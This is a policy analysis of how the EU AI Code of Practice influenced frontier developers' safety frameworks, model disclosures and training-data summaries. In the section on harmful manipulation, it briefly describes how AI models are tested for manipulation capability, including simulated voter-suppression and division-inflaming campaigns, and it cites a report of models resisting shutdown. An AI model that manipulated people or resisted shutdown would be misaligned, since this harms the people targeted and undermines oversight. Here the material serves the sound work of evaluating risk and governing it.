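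In their better-known argument, about a "Brussels side-effect", Almada and Radu assume that parts of the Act do spread. They expected this for general-purpose models, because small companies that build on someone else's model can't make a European version of it, and even large ones might find a separate version too expensive. They objected that the Act treats AI much like a product that might injure someone, which works poorly for harms to democracy or fundamental rights. Companies that followed the Act everywhere might then neglect those harms everywhere. The concern is probably less serious for the Code's safety chapter, since weapons and cyberattacks resemble conventional safety hazards more closely than discrimination does. This reasoning applies less well to harmful manipulation, the Code's fourth risk.

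*Brussels effect or experimentalism?* instead describes the Act's influence abroad as closer to experimentalist governance, in which governments try different rules for a shared problem and revise them as they learn from one another. EU rules could then still affect developers elsewhere, through better testing or reporting methods that others choose to adopt. Campos hoped for something similar when he said that the Code could raise the ceiling.

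### Signs of EU-only compliance

If the sceptics are right, developers should have responded to the EU rules that took effect in August 2025 mostly with new documents. A company would put material that only the EU wanted, such as a section on manipulation, in a European supplement rather than in its main safety framework. System cards would be no more detailed than before, except where California's law required it from January 2026. Companies would release some models to American users first and finish testing them in the months before the European launch.

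Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations are a good test of this view. The EU presumes that they pose systemic risk, while California's and South Korea's duties for frontier models begin at 10^26. A developer that complies only for the EU would send the AI Office a report on such a model but publish no risk assessment anywhere. Outsiders could check whether an assessment had been published, although they would often have to estimate how much computation the training took.

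Outsiders cannot check the reports that companies send to the AI Office, so the view is hard to test from public documents. A company's website could stay unchanged whether it sends the office excellent reports or very little. Changes to models and launch dates are better evidence. The view would be doubtful if developers changed a model for all users and cited the Code as the reason, or delayed an American launch to finish a test that only the Code requires.

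## The view that developers were already moving this way

The Code may have mostly written down what leading developers already did, whereas both of these earlier views assume that the EU rules called for something new. In its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), the Commission promised a final Code "incorporating state-of-the-art practices". This gives some support to the reading because a handful of companies had themselves developed many of those practices in AI safety.

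### Safety frameworks before August 2025

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. Such a policy sets capability thresholds. One of Anthropic's is the point at which a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The company tests its models against each threshold and, if a model reaches one, must strengthen its security and safeguards before going further.

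OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework later in 2023, and Google DeepMind had a Frontier Safety Framework by May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compared the three policies and found the same basic structure in each. EU lawmakers settled the Act's rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, so at least Anthropic's policy can't have been a response to the final text. But lawmakers had been debating such rules since ChatGPT appeared a year earlier, and developers knew that some regulation was likely.

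The idea spread through a voluntary agreement at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen companies that signed, including Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to say which risks it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy" the model. Four more companies joined later: 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and NVIDIA.

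By March 2025, nine more frameworks had followed the original three (METR, 2025). The EU published its final Code four months later, so the timing fits the Seoul deadline better than the EU one. But companies writing their frameworks that winter could already read two drafts of the Code and knew that the Act would apply to them from August, so some may have been preparing for both deadlines.

The frameworks seem to have affected at least some releases. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put stronger protections on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. The companies' policies called for roughly this response.

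Other companies did much less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that six of the twenty never published the framework they had promised: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba had neither promised nor published one.

### How much of the Code had a precedent

Papadatos, who supported the Code, described the framework it requires as "similar to existing Frontier AI Safety Policies". Two comparisons from December 2025 can be used to check how similar they are. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) sets passages from the twelve published frameworks beside the corresponding text of the Code and counts how many frameworks contain each of nine elements.

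Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, scored the same twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and note that the criteria resemble some of the Code's provisions. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency. The co-authors include Campos and Papadatos, who both hoped that the Code would raise standards.

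| What the Code requires | Precedent in the twelve frameworks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Security for model weights | 11 include it | METR |
| A procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model | 10 score 50% or more | Stelling and colleagues |
| Risk tiers based on capabilities | 9 set capability thresholds | METR |
| Assessment of harmful manipulation | 2 list it as a risk | METR |
| Written criteria for acceptable risk | All score below 25% | Stelling and colleagues |
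| A search for risks nobody has listed yet | All score 10% or less | Stelling and colleagues |
| Estimates of each risk's probability and severity | None publishes any | Stelling and colleagues |

The industry was therefore familiar with the outline of the Code's safety chapter, but not with much of its detailed risk assessment. A few of the frameworks date from after the duties began, so these figures may slightly overstate how much precedent there was, and the gaps are stronger evidence than the overlaps.

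CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025 that the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices" (CSET, 2025). It cited assessments that found almost no company had defined an acceptable level of risk, and fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported substantive tests for dangers such as bioterrorism. This is a fair objection to the claim that the whole industry already worked as the Code describes, but it applies less to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the most detailed frameworks.

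Stelling and colleagues gave even these two only 34% and 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The scale is demanding because it compares a young industry with ones that have managed catastrophic risks for decades. It also covers only the commitments in companies' frameworks, so a company gets no credit for careful tests it hasn't promised to run.

A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, far more than any company actually scored. The study calls this the peer ceiling. Good practices were spread across companies. G42, of the United Arab Emirates, had committed to yearly external audits, OpenAI had a board committee that could review safety decisions, and Microsoft had the clearest rules on which executives were responsible for risk. The Code's drafters also drew on practices that only a few companies had adopted. *Third-party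 compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that Anthropic and G42 had already promised to have outsiders check whether they followed their own frameworks, and that the third draft of the Code mentioned such reviews.

No single company was already taking every measure in the Code, which weakens the view somewhat. Even if each measure had a precedent somewhere, a company that had to adopt all of them would still have to change.

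### How developers took part in the drafting

Lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the Act late in the legislative process. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), this is why the provisions on it left so much for the Code to settle. Drafting began with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 people on 30 September 2024. Experts appointed by the Commission published drafts on 14 November, 19 December and 11 March 2025, and the final Code followed in July, more than two months late.

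All participants could comment on the drafts, but model developers also had their own workshops. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), these would let developers talk directly with the chairs during all four rounds of drafting. The Commission justified this by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to developers.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, investigated the process using lobbying papers and interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that fifteen of the companies invited to the developers' workshops, nearly half, were American. Some 350 other organisations were left with crowded plenaries and working groups, where they had to submit questions in advance through an app and could react to speakers only with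 emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied that anyone had received "structural favouring". Google made its own complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

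The drafts moved towards what the companies wanted, regardless of who had better access. The second draft separated systemic risks, which developers would have to assess, from additional risks, which they could choose to consider. Google and Microsoft argued, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged with the optional risks, and the third draft put it there. On copyright, the drafters replaced a duty to do due diligence on other people's datasets with a duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. They also replaced a ban on using a model to infringe copyright with a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output.

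ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament protested to the Commission that drafts of the code were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had agreed. In late June, shortly before the code was published, Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Tech Policy Press) that a few American companies were still pressing the Commission to put their interests above those of 1,000 stakeholders.

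Discrimination is not among the four risks that signatories must always assess under the final Code. Signatories are still expected to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more say over which of these count. The people who wrote the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" in a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

This history partly supports the view. When developers help write a rule and win concessions, the result is usually closer to what they already do. But companies have little reason to lobby against a rule that describes their current practice, so their objections also show where the drafts would have required them to change. One participant from a nonprofit told the two campaign groups that developers had resisted the measures on external evaluation and risk mitigation, but this was "nothing compared to"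 their resistance on copyright. The claim that companies were already doing what the Code requires is therefore more plausible for safety than for copyright.

### Whether a legal duty stops developers from backsliding

Suppose that the leading developers really had been doing most of this already. The EU rules could still matter by preventing them from stopping.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that AI companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. The companies did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow their safety frameworks, partly because little information is public.

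xAI shows how a commitment can disappear. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded them, and the final framework of August 2025 no longer included the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They found that other developers had weakened commitments as well, often without a clear justification. Without a log of changes, they argue, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat.

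Anthropic, one of the leading developers, has itself argued for legal duties. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, published in December 2025, it said that the law turned practices responsible laboratories already followed into requirements, so companies could no longer quietly drop them when their models improved or their rivals put them under pressure. Anthropic had endorsed the California law and did not say the same of the EU's.

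The argument applies only partly to the EU, because anyone can notice when a commitment disappears from a framework published under California's law, but the public may never see the framework a company sends to the AI Office. However, the Code directly addresses the problem that Stelling and colleagues describe. Each time a signatory updates its framework, it must include a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed, and the framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art". A company that weakened its commitments would therefore have to explain the change to the AI Office.

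A legal duty also protects only the commitments it covers. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which it revised in February 2026, and uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements. It can still change the voluntary policy as long as it meets its legal duties. Companies may also promise less once regulators can hold them to their promises. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development.

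If the EU rules prevent backsliding, the effect will be hard to detect, because a company that keeps testing its models looks the same whether or not it would otherwise have stopped. The best evidence would be a developer that dropped voluntary practices under commercial pressure but kept similar ones required by law.

### Expected changes at leaders and laggards

If this view is right, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should have changed little since August 2025 apart from producing new compliance documents. Their frameworks would have kept developing in the directions they had already taken. The view can be tested against the parts of the Code that had few precedents. If all three companies began to estimate the probability of each risk, or to define acceptable risk in measurable terms, soon after the Code required it, existing trends would be a poor explanation.

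Companies that had done less should have changed more. Amazon and Microsoft, both full signatories, scored 18% in the SaferAI study. xAI, which signed the safety chapter, scored 5% for its commitments on reducing risks. Mistral AI is a useful case because it promised a framework in Seoul, didn't publish one, and then signed the Code. If it has since written one for a systemic-risk model, the EU rules are a more likely reason than a voluntary promise it had already failed to keep. But not finding a framework on Mistral's website would prove little, since the company may have sent one only to the AI Office.

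If safety practices were spreading through the industry regardless of the EU rules, developers that do little business in Europe should have improved theirs about as quickly as those with many European customers.

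## Whether safety frameworks moved towards the EU Code

Most large Western developers publish their safety frameworks, so outsiders can compare versions from before and after August 2025, when the EU duties began. Google DeepMind has revised its framework twice since then, while Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a second framework that explains how they meet legal requirements. All three companies now cover more of the EU Code's provisions, most visibly on harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind made its changes in the single framework that governs its frontier models worldwide, but Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs mainly in the new compliance documents, which makes it harder to tell whether their general approach to safety has changed.

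### Where the frameworks stood in late 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, compared companies' frameworks with the Code in November 2025. Its four tables cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern the whole process. The first column of each table has the Code's text, and the others cover eight developers, five of them Western: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The table in its *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) starts from the four risks that signatories must always consider, and from a measure on open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. The table in its *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) includes the rule that signatories base "go/no-go decisions" on whether a model's risks are acceptable.

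Even the more detailed frameworks defined their thresholds loosely. The Code, as METR quotes it, requires risk tiers that are "measurable" and describe what a model can do. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), OpenAI had two levels for each risk, High and Critical, and linked both to safeguards. But it described the levels almost entirely in words and did not make clear which tests or scores would show that a model had reached them. Google DeepMind also used verbal thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. A verbal threshold can still be measurable if the company states what evidence would meet it, so the missing link to tests was probably a bigger gap than the lack of numbers.

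Three of the five Western frameworks in this comparison predate the duties: OpenAI's (April 2025), Anthropic's (May) and Meta's (July). xAI's (20 August) and Google DeepMind's (22 September) came later. The tables are therefore more useful as a baseline than as a test of what the Code changed.

The SaferAI study, in which the median company scored 18%, provides a second baseline. Stelling and colleagues supported each of their 780 scores with quotations and reasons, and broke the results down by area. The table shows each area's median and its peer ceiling, which is the score a company would get by combining the best provisions of all twelve companies.

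| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas researchers are still working out how to analyse the risks of frontier AI. Few companies had done so. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75% and Microsoft 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. The Code's requirement to assign responsibility for risk was new to most signatories, but they could write down such a commitment fairly quickly. The study measures only whether a company has written down a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it.

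METR's comparison of December 2025 lists the risks that each framework covered. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Company | Framework | Risks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyber operations, autonomous AI research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
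| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0, September 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, first published by March 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, first published by March 2025 | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | CBRN and cyber weapons, loss of control |
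| Meta | Frontier AI Framework 1.1, July 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks |
| Mistral AI | None among the twelve that METR lists | |

Microsoft, Amazon and xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter by then, but none of their frameworks listed harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four risks. xAI is the clearest case, because it published its framework less than three weeks after the duties began. Its framework did include loss of control, another of the four. Meta's framework covered neither manipulation nor loss of control. Meta has not signed the Code, and Article 55 does not name the four risks, so these omissions do not by themselves show that Meta broke the law.

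METR found that the same four companies all set conditions for halting the release of a dangerous model, but only Microsoft and Meta set conditions for halting its development. xAI's framework was the only one of the four without a timetable for testing.

After four months, the public frameworks of companies that had done less before the Code showed little sign that these companies were changing more than others because of it. That is a short time to rewrite a company's risk management, and the AI Office had promised signatories some leniency for the first year. Signatories, including Mistral AI, may also have sent the office fuller documents than they published.

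### What the three leading developers changed

Two leading developers now cite the EU Code when describing their frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and said it shows how the company's practices align with California's law and "the EU AI Act's Code of Practice for General Purpose AI". Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework dates from December 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists California's law and "the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice" as the regimes that framework serves.

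Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the company's policy, has no such passage in its sections on risk assessment, security or governance. A footnote lists the work that informed it, which includes a UK government page, METR's collection of frameworks, Anthropic's compliance framework for California and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but no EU documents.

The table compares the three companies' frameworks with six of the Code's main requirements. Anthropic's entries combine its two frameworks, and OpenAI's 2026 entries refer to its new one.

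| The Code's demand | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers | May 2025: thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research. September 2026: also two tiers for manipulation | April 2025: two levels for each of three risks. May 2026: also covers manipulation and loss of control | February 2025: critical levels, none for manipulation. April 2026: one for manipulation, plus lower levels for some other risks |
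| Acceptance criteria | May 2025: keep risks acceptable whatever rivals do. February 2026: weigh risks against benefits in public reports | April 2025: no release of a model at High until safeguards reduce the risk enough | April 2026: a written rule for each kind of threshold |
| Security goal | May 2025: standard excludes sophisticated insiders. February 2026: maintain or improve existing protections | April 2025: suitable controls for models at High. May 2026: a part on managing security risk | September 2025: a general security level. April 2026: adds insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers |
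| Outside evaluation | September 2026: outside evaluators' findings inform launch decisions | May 2026: covers input from outside experts | April 2026: outside experts "as needed" |
| Assigned responsibility | Since 2023: a Responsible Scaling Officer. April 2026: an independent trust also approves outside reviewers | April 2025: an internal advisory group approves threat models | September 2025: no governance section. April 2026: a short one |
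| Update rules | Since May 2025: a changelog, and marked-up copies of most new versions | April 2025: provides for updates | April 2026: review at least once a year |

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved towards the Code on risk tiers and on external or internal oversight, but they have moved in different directions on risk acceptance and security. OpenAI has kept its Preparedness Framework and added a new document. According to Aesop Academy (2026), the new document also covers model reporting and incident response, which the Code regulates in detail. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond current law.

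These dates don't distinguish the EU's influence from California's. OpenAI published its new framework about five months after California's law took effect and roughly ten weeks before the Commission could begin enforcing the EU rules. Google's yearly review could also serve both regimes, since Aesop Academy describes California's requirement as an annual framework.

### Wording that Google DeepMind shares with the Code

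Parts of version 3.1 closely resemble the Code, although Google DeepMind does not mention it in these sections. The Code's text here comes from the Future of Life Institute's quotations in the two tables on identifying and governing risks and in its *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

| Subject | EU Code, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What to consider when analysing a risk | "model capabilities, model propensities, and model affordances" | "characteristics, capabilities, propensities, and affordances of our models" |
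| When a company may proceed | "systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" | "risks stemming from the model remain acceptable" |
| Who is responsible | "across all organizational levels" | "across all levels of the organization" |

Three matches of this kind are unlikely to be a coincidence. The simplest explanation is that whoever drafted version 3.1 had the Code in mind, but both texts may have borrowed from the same earlier work. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that company frameworks served as a foundation for several AI laws, including the EU AI Act. A company's wording can therefore enter the Code and later reappear in company frameworks. Shared wording is better evidence of the Code's influence when it is specific and absent from the company's earlier versions.

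Even then, a company can adopt the Code's wording without adopting its requirements. The Code sets out a four-part division of responsibility for risk, but Google's new governance section is one short paragraph saying that the company has allocated responsibilities, without identifying who holds them. A GovAI researcher makes this criticism in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), adding that the section doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google may have given the AI Office these details privately.

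Security is a better test, because here the text changed in substance. Google uses a scale from RAND, a research organisation, which ranks levels of protection by the attackers they should withstand. Earlier versions of its framework recommended Level 2 for models that could be dangerously misused. Version 3.1 recommends a "Security Level 2+", with extra measures against "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors". The Code's minimum standard names the same two groups. Google's examples of the extra measures include:

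- a dedicated team for insider risk;
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access;
- simulated attacks by well-resourced opponents;
- a team that looks for intruders around the clock.

The framework does not establish that Google has taken these measures since the Code appeared. Google notes that its actual security "may commonly exceed the baseline levels recommended here", so the new text may describe what it was already doing. Google can also accept weaker protection if rivals protect similar models no better, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. If it has taken the measures since the Code appeared, this would be one of the clearest cases of a European standard protecting people everywhere, because stolen weights are equally dangerous wherever they were stolen.

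The rules on accepting risk leave Google similar discretion. It will release a model that has reached a misuse threshold only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It bases this judgement partly on whether other companies already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, in which case its own release would add little risk. Stelling and colleagues had warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. They had also criticised words such as "severe" and "acceptable" as subjective. Version 3.1 organises the decision more clearly but still relies on those words.

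The timing of assessments in Google's framework fits worldwide adoption fairly well. Google assesses a new frontier model's dangerous capabilities before its "first external deployment", with an exception for low-risk cases such as a small group of trusted testers. The rule applies wherever the first users are, so it doesn't allow Google to postpone the assessment when those users are American.

### Harmful manipulation as a test case

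Harmful manipulation is the easiest of the Code's four risks to trace because only Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's frameworks listed it, out of the twelve that METR compared in December 2025. If developers assessed this risk only for the EU, it should appear in their filings to the AI Office and nowhere else.

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical level for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the duties began. The company was concerned about models that people could misuse to change others' beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. A representative told Axios that Google had developed new evaluations for this, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

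Google DeepMind (2026) later described how such an experiment works. Researchers record participants' attitudes on a subject, then randomly assign them to three groups: one uses no AI, one uses a model that hasn't been explicitly instructed to steer them, and one uses a model that has. Afterwards the researchers measure the participants' attitudes again, observe what they do, and debrief them. The tests measure both how well manipulation works and how readily the model attempts it. Google published this research openly and linked it to its framework.

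Version 3.1 keeps the level but labels it "exploratory", and Google warns that it may change substantially as research develops. Google recommends Security Level 2+ for a model that reaches it. The company argues against stricter security because harm from manipulation would unfold relatively slowly, giving society time to defend itself. The manipulation level is in the same document as Google's levels for weapons and cyberattacks, so it applies to Google's frontier models wherever the company sells them.

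Critics pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had dropped manipulation as a risk category in April 2025, according to Marchetti (2026) in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*. Three months later, the final Code required signatories to cover it. OpenAI signed, and its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers manipulation alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. Google might have added manipulation even without the Code, since its researchers were studying it, but that explanation is less convincing for OpenAI, which had recently decided to leave it out. However, OpenAI brought manipulation back in the document that explains how it meets legal requirements, so this is weaker evidence that the company's general approach changed.

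Anthropic's case is similar, and it allows a rough comparison between California's law and the EU Code. When Anthropic announced its compliance framework in December 2025, in a post about the California law, it listed cyberattacks, CBRN threats, sabotage and loss of control, but not manipulation. By July 2026, it was describing the same framework as covering harmful manipulation too. Anthropic evidently hadn't thought California's law required it to cover manipulation, so the EU Code is a more likely reason for the addition.

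The Frontier Compliance Framework sets two tiers for manipulation. A model reaches the lower tier if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in an influence campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach the higher tier, it must be able to run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit people's trust, and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

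Anthropic tests this by giving a model tools for simulated social media platforms and telling it to run a campaign lasting several weeks. In one scenario, the model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, it looks for divisions between groups in a country and inflames them. The platforms ban accounts and limit how often the model can post, so it has to adapt. Anthropic uses a version of the model with less training to refuse harmful requests, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do.

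On the hardest setting, Mythos 5.1 had a median score of 29.5 out of 32 in the voting scenario and 28.5 in the other. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July, scored 23.5 and 26. Mythos 5.1's scores fall within the range for the higher tier, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive for two reasons. The model was close to the maximum score, so the test could no longer distinguish between levels of ability near the threshold. The test also used other copies of Claude to simulate the targets, and a simulation cannot show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief.

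This is a fair account of the test's limits, but it also shows how hard it is to write the measurable tiers the Code requires. Anthropic's tiers contain percentages and look more precise than most, but its own test could not determine whether the model had reached the higher tier. Google's experiments with human participants address part of this gap, and the Code could lead to better methods in this way even if no regulator ever rejects a report.

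Neither Anthropic nor Google limits this work to the EU. Anthropic published its results in the system card for a model used worldwide, and because it tested the model itself, the findings apply equally to American users. Anthropic reported in the Opus 5 system card that it had run the same kind of test before the July release. But it places the results under the safety of AI agents, outside the part of the card on its voluntary policy. A model's manipulation score therefore does not have the same standing under that policy as a result on biological weapons.

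### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic's voluntary policy hasn't followed the Code in the same way. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic said it wanted to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. It will address additional or different legal requirements "through separate documents". The policy's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research, but not manipulation.

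Version 3.0 moved away from the Code on how to decide whether risks are acceptable. The previous version committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. GovAI notes that the original policy had also committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that a careful developer who stops while others continue could leave the world less safe, because the least careful companies would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to follow them where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

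The Code has no such condition about competitors. Anthropic's criteria for acceptable risk can take account of other companies, as Google's do, but Anthropic must write the criteria down and justify each decision to the AI Office. The legal commitment may now be firmer than the voluntary one on this point.

Insider threats were another test of whether the Code would change Anthropic's practice. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its main security standard was meant to stop. In Version 3.0, it promises to maintain or improve that standard's protections but does not add those insiders back. It plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by staff, but only in connection with its most advanced threshold, for models that could automate research. The compliance framework also covers how Anthropic protects its model weights,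 and may go further.

Some changes to the voluntary policy do bring it closer to the Code. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and aims to have independent outsiders review them. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can elect members of Anthropic's board, has been able to request such a review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also keeps a public changelog for the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

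At least one of these improvements had nothing to do with the EU. In April 2026, Anthropic made its threshold for automated AI research much more specific because, it said, readers had found the earlier wording ambiguous. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research appears to be doubling the pace of progress. This is closer to the measurable tier that the Code calls for.

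Although Anthropic has two frameworks, its compliance with the EU rules does not seem to be limited to Europe. The compliance framework is public, serves California's law as well as the Code, and applies to models that Anthropic sells worldwide. It uses EU terms such as "systemic risk", even though California's law refers to catastrophic risk. Under this framework, Anthropic also consults outside evaluators, whose findings inform its decision to launch a model, so it would make little sense to launch in the United States before consulting them.

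Anthropic and OpenAI each chose a single public document for both regimes, even though California could fine them for breaking the EU commitments in it. They apparently thought the convenience of one framework outweighed that risk, which is roughly the calculation Bradford's theory predicts.

The arrangement still gives users outside Europe and California less than a general commitment would. Anthropic applies the compliance framework to models "that fall under applicable regulatory regimes", which currently include the main models it sells, because it sells them in both places. If the EU dropped manipulation from the Code, Anthropic could remove it from the compliance framework without changing its voluntary policy. Google would have to remove it from the framework that covers all its frontier models, and customers and researchers everywhere would see the change. The GovAI researcher who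 reviewed version 3.1 did not think Anthropic and OpenAI needed to separate their frameworks, and tentatively welcomed Google's decision to keep one.

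## What developers disclose about their models since August 2025

Safety frameworks cover all of a company's models. For information about a particular model, outsiders depend on what its developer publishes, usually in a system card or on a download page. Researchers have so far found 80 of the training-content summaries that the EU requires developers to publish, and most give few details. There is little sign that developers are publishing more about computing power and energy use, which the EU lets them keep confidential.

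### What the documentation form and the template cover

According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU Code's Model Documentation Form covers:

- the model's licence and how the company distributes it;
- its name, version and release date, and the company responsible;
- its architecture, its size, and the formats it accepts and produces;
- the uses the developer intends and permits;
- the software and hardware it depends on;
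- how the developer trained it, and the reasons for the main design choices;
- the source, type, scope and volume of the training data, how the developer selected and cleaned it, and any steps against bias;
- the computing power and energy used to train and run the model.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls the template a "common minimal baseline" for what developers must make public. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a six-page document with three sections. The first identifies the developer and the model and lists the kinds of data used, such as text or images. The main section has six parts, for public datasets, private datasets, material crawled from the web, user data, synthetic data and other data. The last covers how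 the developer dealt with rights reservations and removed illegal content.

Developers can complete the template without publishing anything about computing power, energy or risk, because it has no fields for them. It does cover data, but there the Commission tried to balance openness against protecting trade secrets. Maynard, who has compiled the summaries into a dataset, notes that developers report data sizes only in broad bands, which limits what anyone can learn from a single summary.

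### Who has published a summary

In January 2026, five months after the duty began, Blankvoort and colleagues searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI and found none. They found four from smaller developers: the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash, Bria AI, and Hugging Face, which runs the largest website for sharing AI models. Microsoft had published a "data summary" with its Phi-4 model that resembled the template but did not mention the Act. Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv at the time that they were still working out what the rules required.

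The number then rose quickly. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. That count comes from the lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries and also names 46 models that the lab believes should have one but don't.

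The table shows the large Western developers on that list. The grades run from A+ to F, and the lab has not yet graded 12 of Microsoft's summaries and one each from Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Developer | Summaries found | Transparency | Usefulness | Models listed as lacking one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | D to C+ | F to C | 1 |
| Anthropic | 9 | C to C+ | D+ | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | C+ | D+ | 4 |
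| Mistral | 5 | C | C | 2 |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ | 0 |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C | 14 |
| xAI | 2 | C to C+ | C | 0 |
| Amazon | 1 | C+ | C+ | 1 |
| IBM | 0 | – | – | 4 |

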